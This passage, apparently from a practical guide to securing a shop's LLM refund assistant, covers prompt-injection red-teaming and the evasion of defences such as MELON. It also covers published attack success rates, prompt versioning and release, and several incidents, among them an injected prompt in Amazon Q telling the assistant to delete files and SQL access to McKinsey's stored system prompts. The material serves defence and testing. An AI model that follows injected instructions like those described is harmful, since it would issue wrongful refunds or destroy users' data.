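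MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from an injection. An attacker who knew this wrote text that told the model to behave differently when summarising. The search program did not have this information but still found attacks that worked only in the first run.

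These percentages don't show which defence is best, because Nasr and colleagues used different tests and attacks for different defences. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their attacks on detectors could use the detector's confidence score, but a dishonest customer has neither. The researchers say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would cost. That is the right standard for a claim of robustness, but a shop also cares about cost, since few people would rent a cluster of computers to get a £40 refund.

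The human results weaken the objection. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with limited information and feedback, and they still produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against repeated requests and 69 against MELON. None of the 12 defences works by limiting permissions or enforcing a refund policy in code, so the study is not evidence against those measures.

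### What people add to automated attacks

On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants as a group succeeded in all of them. Hundreds of people with different ideas could try each scenario, and only one had to succeed, so this doesn't mean that a typical person beats the program. A company that hires two testers would probably not get the same result as the group.

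The comparison also dates from 2025, and automated attackers have improved since. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, combines search and reinforcement learning with ideas from people. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and reports that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to these attacks. OpenAI still uses human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

The shop's most useful human testers may be its own refund staff. They know which stories customers tell, which ones are hard to check, and where the policy has exceptions. A program can produce thousands of variations on a story about a damaged vase, but somebody first has to notice that the shop can't check whether a vase arrived broken.

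### What developers report for current models

Developers publish a new model's test results in a system card. In September 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed injection results for Claude Fable 5.1, along with new results for Claude Opus 5. The table gives both models' attack success rates with extended reasoning on.

| Test | Tries per scenario | What the rate measures | Fable 5.1, safeguards off | Fable 5.1, safeguards on | Opus 5, safeguards off | Opus 5, safeguards on |
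|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Chance of at least one success | 1.0% | Not reported | 4.8% | Not reported |
| Coding, older Shade attacker | 200 | Share of all tries | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | Share of all tries | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | Share of all tries | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
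| Web browsing | 10 | Share of all tries | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |

The safeguards are separate checks that inspect tool results for injections before the model acts on them. In the browsing test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

The two coding rows differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. Opus 5 looked fairly safe against the older attacker, but the stronger one succeeded in nine out of ten tries without safeguards. With safeguards on, most tries against either model failed, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

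Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios and had 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the target so well, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But Gray Swan trained the older attacker against earlier Claude models and didn't adapt it to the new ones, so its success rates may be lower than a fully adapted attacker would achieve.

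Even with the injection safeguards off, other classifiers passed some requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was against it. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks in all 2,826 requests it answered itself. This may overstate its resistance, because the classifiers could have diverted the attacks most likely to work. The combined figure for both models is the relevant one for customers, because the product uses both.

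OpenAI's figures are less detailed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives rates equivalent to 0.01% and 2.87% for the newer GPT-6 Sol. These averages don't show how likely an attacker is to succeed over 15 or 200 tries. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, so the direct result measures resistance to an attacker the model had trained against, and a different attacker might do better.

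Summaries of system cards also need careful reading. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an outside review of an earlier card. That card reported that the new model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections, but the reviewers complained that Anthropic disclosed this quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

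### A vendor's benchmark

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models from many developers on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor adapted attacks found by its own researchers and added them to tasks from an existing benchmark. At medium reasoning effort, and with apparently five runs per case, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5.

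PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, so it has a reason to choose tasks and attacks that make models look vulnerable. This matters more for the absolute rates than for the comparison between models, although attacks developed against one company's products could also disadvantage that company's models.

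The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be chance. The order among the leading models is less certain. PromptArmor's 95% intervals for Gemini 4 Carbon (±2.2 percentage points) and GPT-6 Astra (±3.8 points) overlap. Their widths are roughly what 200 independent runs would give. If the runs include repeats of the same cases, the real uncertainty is larger.

### Why scores from different tests don't form a ranking

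GPT-5.6 Sol has an attack success rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's indirect tests and 33.3% in FrontierBreach. Both can be correct, because the tasks and attacks differ. FrontierBreach is the only one of these tests that included both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse. A buyer who instead compared OpenAI's 3.77% with PromptArmor's 10.0% for Claude Opus 5 would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was safer.

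A benchmark can change while keeping the same name. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the figure was 4.8%. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the testing arrangements had changed, but the model had not become weaker. Anthropic leaves out its results for models that contestants attacked in the competitions that supplied the attacks, because many of the attacks were tailored to those models and they typically do worse.

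Differences in the number of tries can make progress look greater than it is. In an earlier browsing test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker with 100 tries per environment succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The zero for Fable 5.1 comes from a test with ten tries per scenario and attacks that testers had developed against another model. Safeguards have probably improved, but these two figures can't show by how much.

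A fair comparison uses the same tasks, attackers, number of tries and judges for every model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) does this for three Anthropic models, with 7,826 harmful requests and the same panel of five judges. But it measures jailbreaks, so the shop can learn little from it about refunds. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) bases an adaptive method on a study of 14 models and isolates one variable at a time. The shop could do the same on a small scale by changing only the model and keeping the prompt, tools and attacks the same.

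### From a model's score to the shop's risk

The same model can be safe in one application and easy to attack in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

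Anthropic measures how often a model follows an injected instruction. A delivery note that falsely records a manager's approval may contain no instruction, so a model could score perfectly and still pay a refund because of it. The argument that real attackers have few tries and know little about the target is also weaker for the shop, because its refund policy is public and a customer can practise on the live assistant with questions that look like ordinary complaints.

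The application can also be safer than the score suggests, because the refund service's checks still apply when an attacker controls the model. The shop should use published scores to choose two or three models, then attack its own application running on each one. It should also find out whether the developer's safeguards run when the shop's software calls the model, or only in the developer's own products.

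### How long a campaign should run, and what it costs

A short red-team campaign can make a system look safer than it is. In the nine-defence experiment described earlier, defences that looked safe after 25 rounds later failed completely. A single try at each scenario would have missed most of the weaknesses in Opus 4.6.

The shop could start with 200 tries for each combination of forbidden outcome and slot, and record when each success occurs. If new kinds of attack are still succeeding near the end, the campaign is too short. If nothing new has worked for a long time, the attacker may have run out of new attacks to generate, so the shop should try another attacking model, a different starting technique or a person before it stops.

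Testers should have the system prompt and a description of every defence, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. A real attacker might need weeks to work these out, and paying testers to rediscover them wastes money. MELON's results show how much this knowledge can help.

Model calls are fairly cheap. Testing five forbidden outcomes in each of four slots, with 200 tries per combination, takes 4,000 tries. Suppose each try uses 9,000 input tokens and 900 output tokens over several calls. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a try would cost about 11 cents and the campaign about $430. An attacking model that used as many tokens would double the cost. Two testers working for a week at $50 an hour each would cost $4,000.

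It therefore makes sense to run the automated attacks first and have people work on the goals the program couldn't reach. The shop needs a full campaign before launch and another when it changes the model or gives the assistant a new tool. A business whose assistant can move large sums should spend much more on testing, because attackers will spend more trying to break it.

### Turning findings into stored tests

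Once a search program finds an attack that works, it produces many versions of it, so a thousand successful attacks may all exploit one weakness. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, warns about this and reports research in which training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack. If the shop stored every success, its regression suite would be slow and would mostly test the same weakness.

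Testers should first rerun each attack to see how reliably it works, then remove parts of it until it fails, an ablation that shows which parts matter. Two long notes with different wording belong in the same group if both depend on a false claim that the payment system rejected a smaller amount. The shop can store a few attacks from each group, together with the order record, the settings, the forbidden outcome and a harmless version of the task.

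Attacks that work on several models are especially worth keeping because they are more likely to keep working after the shop changes its model. Gray Swan built its benchmark by removing duplicates and selecting 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models.

After a repair, the stored attack should fail, but it may fail only because the repair blocks its exact wording. Testers should therefore start a new adaptive search from the old attack. If a few revisions make it work again, the developer has not fixed the underlying weakness.

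### What a failed attack can establish

Red teaming can show that an application has a fault but can't prove that it has none. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

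The best reply is that a failed attack still counts as evidence, and that it counts for more when the attacker is good. Let *q* be the probability, before the campaign, that the application has a serious weakness, and *d* the chance that the campaign would find such a weakness if it existed. If the campaign finds nothing, the probability falls to

*q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*)

With *q* at 50%, a clean result from a campaign that would find nine weaknesses in ten reduces the probability to about 9%. If the campaign would find only two in ten, a clean result reduces it to 44%, so the shop has learned very little. A clean result from a fixed list of old attacks is therefore much weaker evidence than one from a determined red team.

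The shop can estimate *d* by having a developer plant faults in a copy of the application, perhaps by deleting the refund limit from the prompt or letting the model receive a staff note, and counting how many the red team finds. The estimate will probably be too high for real faults, because the developer can plant only the kinds that somebody at the shop has already thought of.

The shop can test its protection against the largest losses without relying on this estimate. During testing, it can replace the model with a simple program that requests every forbidden action directly, including refunds on other customers' orders, amounts above the limit and two refunds at the same moment. The refund service should reject them all. Because the service accepts only a few kinds of input and follows fixed rules, developers can check it far more thoroughly than a model's response to language. The red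 team can then spend its time on harms that code can't block, such as a false promise to a customer.

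## Versioning and releasing prompt changes

A test or red-team result applies only to the version of the application that was tested, and it may no longer hold if a developer rewrites even one line of the prompt. When something goes wrong, the company can't investigate properly unless it knows exactly what the model received. It therefore needs a record of each version and a fixed procedure for replacing one version with the next.

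### What a version record contains

The model's behaviour depends on the system prompt, the rest of the request and the model's settings. To reproduce a conversation, the shop therefore has to store all of the following together.

| Part | What to store | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The text and the code that fills the slots | The code starts cutting delivery notes short |
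| Model | The exact version, and any model that takes over when the first is unavailable | The provider switches a general model name to a newer version |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and maximum reply length | The provider changes a default |
| Tools | Names, descriptions and permitted arguments | A developer rewords the refund tool's description |
| Retrieval sources | The help page's text and the list of order fields the software fetches | Staff edit the help page |
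| Conversation history | How much the software sends and when it drops older text | The software drops old messages sooner to save money |
| Limits in code | Refund limits and output filters | Somebody raises a limit |

The shop can give each complete set a version number and log that number with every model call. Order records change from hour to hour, so the log also has to include the text the model received. These logs will contain names and addresses, so the shop should limit who can read them and delete them after a set period. Because the model's replies vary, staff investigating a wrongful refund should rerun the request perhaps 20 times and count how often the failure recurs.

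The record should also include the reason for each change. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes storing each prompt with a version identifier, its authors, its purpose and a change log with the reason for every accepted edit. Without such a history, developers have to rely on memory. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025), developers wanted to find earlier versions that had worked, but one said they had hundreds of prompts to search through.

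*A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026) describes an engineering team that keeps its prompts in Git, a program that stores every version of a file. Colleagues review each edit like code, and the team stores sample outputs beside each prompt. When someone finds wording that stops the model from cutting off long tables, later projects get the improvement too. Shared wording can also spread mistakes, so each project still has to run its own tests.

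### How developers change prompts in practice

Most of the evidence about everyday practice comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the change history. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 projects. Developers save their work in commits, each with a short message about what changed. Only 204 of 931 commit messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts", so only about 7% of the messages gave any detail about the prompt change.

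The developers added material more than three times as often as they removed it. About 60% of the changes to a prompt's content affected its detailed instructions and constraints, where a refund limit would be. The system prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected also grew between releases. Old details can build up. One prompt in the collection mentioned model names 753 times, covering 15 models, and any of those mentions could become outdated without causing an error.

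Tafreshipour and colleagues used a model to search for edits that made a prompt contradict itself, then checked the 205 it flagged by hand. They confirmed 15, or about 1.2% of all the changes. One prompt, for example, contained an instruction to write chapters of a meaningful length and a later one to keep them short. If every edit independently had a 1.2% chance of introducing a contradiction, a prompt would have about a 45% chance of gaining at least one over 50 edits. The true risk may be higher, because the model could have missed some contradictions.

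The researchers also tried to check whether edits had the intended effect, but only seven of the 101 projects with documented prompt changes had usable test cases or example inputs. The replies changed as intended in four, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate a rate. The lack of usable tests in the other 94 is a more serious problem, because their developers may have had no systematic way to check an edit either. The data end in August 2024, and businesses with money at stake may be more careful than open-source projects.

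### One change to the support assistant

Suppose the shop decides to drop the instruction to be flexible with unhappy customers and use the safer wording suggested earlier, which allows one seven-day extension per order and leaves other exceptions to staff.

The developer edits a copy and writes down what should change (fewer refunds outside the policy) and what might go wrong (too many customers waiting for staff). A reviewer then compares the two versions of the template line by line. This will show the new sentence, but not that the refund tool's description still mentions "goodwill payments", so the reviewer should also read the whole prompt as the model will receive it, including the tool descriptions and a few sample orders.

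Next, the shop runs both versions on the same cases and lists the cases with different outcomes. These should all involve late returns or requests for exceptions. If the new version refuses an ordinary refund for a faulty kettle, the edit has had an unintended effect.

Testing both versions on the same cases also makes small changes easier to detect, because the shop can ignore every case whose result didn't change. Suppose 12 cases go from right to wrong and 3 go from wrong to right. If the edit made no real difference, each of these 15 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.5% of the time.

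The developer then runs the security suite described earlier, adding attacks on the new rule, such as a customer who asks for a second extension in a new chat. Somebody else has to approve the result, preferably both an engineer and the person responsible for the refund policy. Their approval should apply to one exact version, because otherwise the developer could make a correction after approval and release a version that nobody has tested. To enforce this, software can compute a fingerprint of the approved files, a short code that changes if any character does, and refuse to release anything with a different fingerprint.

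The refund service has to change first, so that it accepts the extra seven days and records that an order has used them. If the prompt goes live before that, the assistant will promise extensions that the service rejects.

The shop can then give the new version to 5% of customers for three days, to 25% for the rest of the week, and finally to everyone. It should assign versions by account rather than by conversation. Otherwise, a customer who got a refusal from the new version could keep opening chats until they got an answer from the old one.

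With 500 refund requests a day, the first stage would cover about 75. A fault that affects 2% of requests would have a 78% chance of appearing at least once, and somebody would still have to notice it. A rare attack probably wouldn't appear at all. Gradual release mainly limits how many customers a bad version affects, so it can't replace the tests.

During the release, the shop should compare the two groups over the same days, because returns rise after Christmas regardless of the prompt. Useful measures include refunds paid, refund requests the service rejected, transfers to staff and complaints. Customers who get undeserved refunds have no reason to complain, so staff should also review a random sample of the refunds the new version pays.

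The shop should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as a single forbidden payment or twice the usual number of transfers. A rollback should restore the entire earlier version, because the old template may never have been tested with the new tools. In this case, a rollback would also bring back the instruction to be flexible, so if the new version fails, the shop may do better to send all requests for exceptions to staff until the developer has fixed it. The shop can do the same when someone finds a serious weakness and there is no time for a week-long release.

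### Anthropic's length limit of April 2026

A company can follow most of this procedure and still release a harmful edit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such case involving its coding agent.

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write long replies, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline on the chosen evaluations, and Anthropic shipped the line with the new model on April 16.

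Users had been complaining about Claude Code since before that release. While investigating these complaints, Anthropic ran more ablations on the prompt, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the length limit had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20, four days after shipping it.

A drop of that size is hard to detect. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the evaluation or say whether the 3% is in percentage points. If the share of tasks solved had fallen from 70% to 67%, the formula given earlier for comparing two versions would require about 3,800 tasks per version. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, but an evaluation with a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the drop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* likewise blames a set of evaluations that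 was too narrow.

Two earlier changes made the cause harder to find. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, and it reversed this on April 7. On March 26, it had shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from a session idle for over an hour. A bug made the code clear it again on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and Anthropic fixed it on April 10. Neither of these changed the wording of the system prompt, so a record of the wording alone would not have helped find them. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

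Anthropic said that it would:

- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt;
- continue using ablations to measure the effect of each line;
- use new tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit;
- restrict changes written for one model to that model;
- add a waiting period, broader evaluations and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable;
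- have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public;
- improve the automated code reviewer it uses internally.

The fourth measure addresses a specific mistake. Anthropic added the length limit because of Opus 4.7, but the line also affected two older models.

Anthropic reported a loss of quality but no attack, and nothing in its account suggests that the length limit made Claude Code easier to hijack. Businesses should still be cautious about their security tests. Quality evaluations missed this loss of quality, so they are even less likely to reveal a loss of security. A developer might also skip the security suite for an edit about length or tone because it seems unrelated, but an experiment described earlier found that a system prompt's wording can greatly change how often jailbreaks succeed.

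Anthropic also had users who noticed the decline and complained, a source of information that a shop under attack would lack. It says the length limit did its damage in combination with other prompt changes, so testing each edit separately could miss a fault that appears only when the edits are released together.

InfoQ quotes a user who objected that Anthropic had changed the prompt without telling anyone. A business that uses a finished product like Claude Code can't record or freeze the vendor's prompt, so it needs scheduled tests to notice such changes. The shop is in a better position because it calls a model directly through Anthropic's programming interface, which these changes did not affect.

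### Edits that skipped review at xAI

Anthropic tested its edit, but xAI twice released prompt changes that colleagues had not reviewed. In February 2025, users who asked Grok about misinformation found an instruction in its visible prompt to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

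Babuschkin said this showed the system working as it should. Publishing the prompt helped people find the problem, but only after Grok had begun giving censored answers. A small company can't expect strangers to read its prompt every day, and having an employee approve the change beforehand would have taken xAI very little effort.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and that its review process "was circumvented". The company did not say who had done this or how. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

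xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Less than two months later, a software update brought withdrawn instructions back into Grok's prompt. Checks on employees' edits might not have caught that, because the old text arrived through other software.

If employees can edit the live prompt directly, they can skip review. The shop should let only its release software change the live prompt, and that software should accept only approved versions. Someone may still need emergency access at night, but using it should immediately alert a second person.

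### When outsiders can change stored prompts

An attacker who can change the stored prompt doesn't need prompt injection, because the model receives the attacker's text as the developer's instructions. Several recent cases came close to this.

In July 2025, an outsider added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install in their editor. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, explains in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the outsider used an access token whose permissions were too broad. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. The code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error. AWS withdrew the version and replaced it with 1.85.0.

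AWS mentions only "malicious code", but AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the code contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources. The extension had nearly a million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, although that isn't the number of people who received the altered version. Only the attacker's mistake protected customers. A required approval before release could have stopped the change.

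A similar case followed in 2026 with an extension for Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, an altered version of the extension tried to run various AI tools with a prompt for collecting sensitive information. In both cases, the attacker seems to have added a new prompt to a product rather than rewritten an assistant's existing instructions.

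CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes an opportunity to do the latter. In February 2026, CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, used an AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could read from and write to the entire production database. It got in through SQL injection. McKinsey's software kept users' values separate from its SQL commands but inserted field names directly into them, and the agent could choose those names.

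The database also contained Lilli's system prompts. An attacker could therefore have rewritten them with a single command and changed the advice that tens of thousands of consultants received, without releasing any software. CodeWall doesn't claim that anyone did. McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had been fixed within hours. McKinsey also said that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data, but did not mention the prompts. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish its exact requests, so outsiders can't verify every step or figure.

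None of these is a confirmed case of an outsider rewriting the system prompt of an assistant in use. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a company that keeps no history of its prompts might never notice. CodeWall writes that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs, but that depends on whether the company records changes to its database. The shop could keep the approved prompt's fingerprint outside the database and have its software check the prompt against that fingerprint before every call. If the two don't match, the software can stop the assistant and alert staff.

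The review process can also expose a model to a prompt that nobody has approved. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes an automated account that, in February 2026, proposed replacing an open-source project's stored instructions for Claude Code with an injection. The project used Claude to review proposed changes, and its software loaded the new instructions as trusted before anyone had approved them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the attack and refused. Restrictions on its tools would also have blocked the unauthorised edit. A safer reviewer would follow the last approved instructions and treat the proposed ones only as text to check.

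### Why a model upgrade counts as a prompt change

Replacing the model can change how the assistant behaves even if the prompt stays the same. In the Handlebars experiment, models differed widely under the same attacks. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a prompt as a specification of behaviour that a new model may interpret differently, and recommends treating a change of model as a release. If one customer question involves several model calls with different prompts, the shop has to retest them all.

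Moving a prompt to a newer model may have only a small effect on ordinary tasks. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that GPT-4-32k passed 100% of the tests, while the newer GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. But a 2% failure rate could be serious if the failures involve refund rules.

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, give a fuller account from Verint, a company whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for customer service staff. The system's model, Claude 3 Haiku, was approaching retirement. The team first tried the existing prompt on possible replacements. Two of OpenAI's open models couldn't reliably produce the required output format. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the team added examples to the prompt. On questions about customer service documents, the remaining models ranged from about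 nine percentage points less accurate than the old one to 13 points more accurate.

The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models. For one model, Casey and colleagues tried rewriting it by hand and with automatic tools, but found no version that was clearly better overall. A change of model therefore doesn't always require a new prompt. They measured correctness, unanswered questions, style and speed, but did not run attacks. The shop would have to test resistance to attacks separately, since a newer model isn't always safer.

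Businesses can't keep the same model forever, because providers eventually switch old models off. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown date, and half came more than 39 days after it. Among the late changes that two reviewers confirmed as genuine, 40% were repairs to a working product and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, so the 82% figure should not be read as the share of applications that failed in use.

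Only 8% of the changes altered a prompt, and 4.5% of the messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Some developers probably ran tests without mentioning them, but most seem to have only replaced the model's name. If the shop did the same, it would release an untested version of its assistant to every customer at once.

Some applications hid the failure. The error handling in one dog breed identifier returned "Golden Retriever" for every failed call. A support assistant could similarly switch to a backup model without anyone noticing. The backup model can be the weak point, as in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, so the shop should run its security suite on that model too, or have staff take over when the main model fails.

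The shop also can't roll back to a version whose model has been retired. According to Kim, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI promises six months for its generally available models. When the notice arrives, the shop should add the retirement date to the version record and start testing a replacement while it can still run the old and new models on the same cases.

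## Safety review and what official rules require

Whoever approves a new version of a prompt should first read the prompt as well as the test results. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write. If nobody at a shop has noticed that its help page now shows readers' comments, the tests won't include an attack through those comments, and the new version will pass. A reviewer who traces each piece of text back to its source can find the gap without running anything.

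### What a reviewer checks

The reviewer should be someone other than the developer who wrote the prompt, and can start by asking why each instruction is there. If the version history doesn't give a reason, the developer can remove the instruction and rerun the tests. If the results don't change, the instruction may be useless, or it may guard against something the tests don't cover. The developer can then delete a rule about greetings, but should keep one about money or customer records until someone works out what it was for.

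Some lines in a prompt have no purpose because a developer copied them from another product. Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, also appear in Cline's prompt. The sentences that introduce the two assistants differ only in the name. Copied text can work well, but it may mention tools or limits that the second product doesn't have.

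Capital letters don't reliably show which lines of a prompt matter. Across the 407 prompts, 468 lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL" were about formatting and style, and only 76 were about protecting the prompt itself.

For each slot, the reviewer lists everyone who can write to it by tracing the value back through the code to the form, page or inbox where a person typed it. Web addresses in the developer's own text need a similar check. ForcedLeak worked because Salesforce still trusted a site whose registration had expired. One prompt that Patsakis and colleagues collected contains six different addresses.

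To decide which rules belong in code, the reviewer can go through the prompt line by line and consider what would happen if the model ignored each one. A customer gets a curt reply if the model ignores a rule about tone, but the shop may lose money if it ignores the refund rule, so the refund service has to enforce that rule too. When code can't settle a case, such as a customer lying about a broken vase, somebody has to accept the risk or take the decision away from the assistant.

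### A review record for the support assistant

The record below is for the shop's original template, with the added line about being flexible.

| Part of the prompt | What the reviewer found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Line 3, refunds within the policy | It doesn't define proof, so a customer's word may be enough | Tell the assistant to rely on the order record, and have the refund service check the policy |
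| Line 4, the refund tool | The model chooses the order and the amount | Limit the tool to the customer's own orders and calculate the amount in code |
| Line 5, the policy page | The software also fetches readers' comments | Fetch only the policy, and let two named employees edit it |
| Line 6, the order record | It includes the delivery note and staff notes | Remove both before filling the slot |
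| Lines 7 and 8, the conversation | The customer has to be able to write here | Limit refund requests per account |
| "Be flexible with unhappy customers" | It sets no limit, and nobody knows who added it | Allow one seven-day extension per order instead |
| Remaining risk | False damage claims, promises the shop can't keep, and up to £2,000 a day in wrongful refunds | The head of customer service accepts this for six months, or until the model, tools or data sources change |

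The person who accepts the remaining risk needs authority over the budget that would pay for a mistake. The developer is a poor choice because they want to release the new version and that budget belongs to someone else. The UK government's *AI Insights*, a guidance page on prompt risks, likewise describes security as a job for legal teams, compliance officers and leadership as well as technical experts. If the assistant could leak customer records, the person responsible for data protection should sign off on that risk.

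The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The shop doesn't know how likely a successful attack is, so the manager has to decide mainly on the possible loss. That loss depends on the daily refund limit and how soon staff would notice an attack. If they check refunds once a week, an attack could cost £14,000 before anyone acts. Checking every day would cut that to about £2,000 and would probably cost less than another round of work on the prompt.

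### How reliable reviewers and automatic checkers are

PromptLint can automate some of the reading by checking prompts against fixed rules, without running a model. When Patsakis and colleagues ran it on their 407 prompts, its rule for detecting secrets flagged four files. They inspected all four and found instructions for handling access tokens and settings, but no credentials.

Four alarms are too few to measure the rule's accuracy. Even if half its alarms were correct on average, it would get four wrong in a row about 6% of the time. The researchers also don't report whether the other 403 files contained secrets that PromptLint missed. The shop should probably still use such a check, since a false alarm takes a minute to dismiss and a real key in the prompt could be expensive.

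PromptLint's security score is less useful. Prompts for app builders and chat assistants scored lowest, averaging 74.2 and 79.4 out of 100, because they contained placeholders, defensive instructions and quoted examples of attacks. The rules matched the wording regardless of its purpose. A developer who edited a prompt to raise its score could delete a warning about injection.

PromptLint's style rules found overlong sentences in 95% of the prompts, vague quantities in 87% and inconsistent terms in 81%. The number of long sentences rose almost exactly in line with the length of the prompt, so counting them added little to a word count. The warnings about vague quantities could still help if the reviewer looked only at lines about money and customer data. For example, "a few days" needs fixing in the refund rule but does no harm in a line about small talk.

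Models can look for faults that depend on meaning, but they also raise false alarms. When Tafreshipour and colleagues used a model to search for contradictory edits, only about one in 14 of its alarms was correct. Human review can miss faults too. It missed the bug that made Claude Code seem forgetful, although that bug was in code, not in a prompt. Neither case shows what share of real faults a reviewer finds, which the shop would need to know before relying on review.

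The shop can roughly estimate how many faults remain undetected by having two people review the same prompt separately. Suppose one finds eight faults and the other finds six, with four on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faults, the prompt has about 12. Together the two reviewers found ten, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones.

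### The UK Code and the ETSI standard

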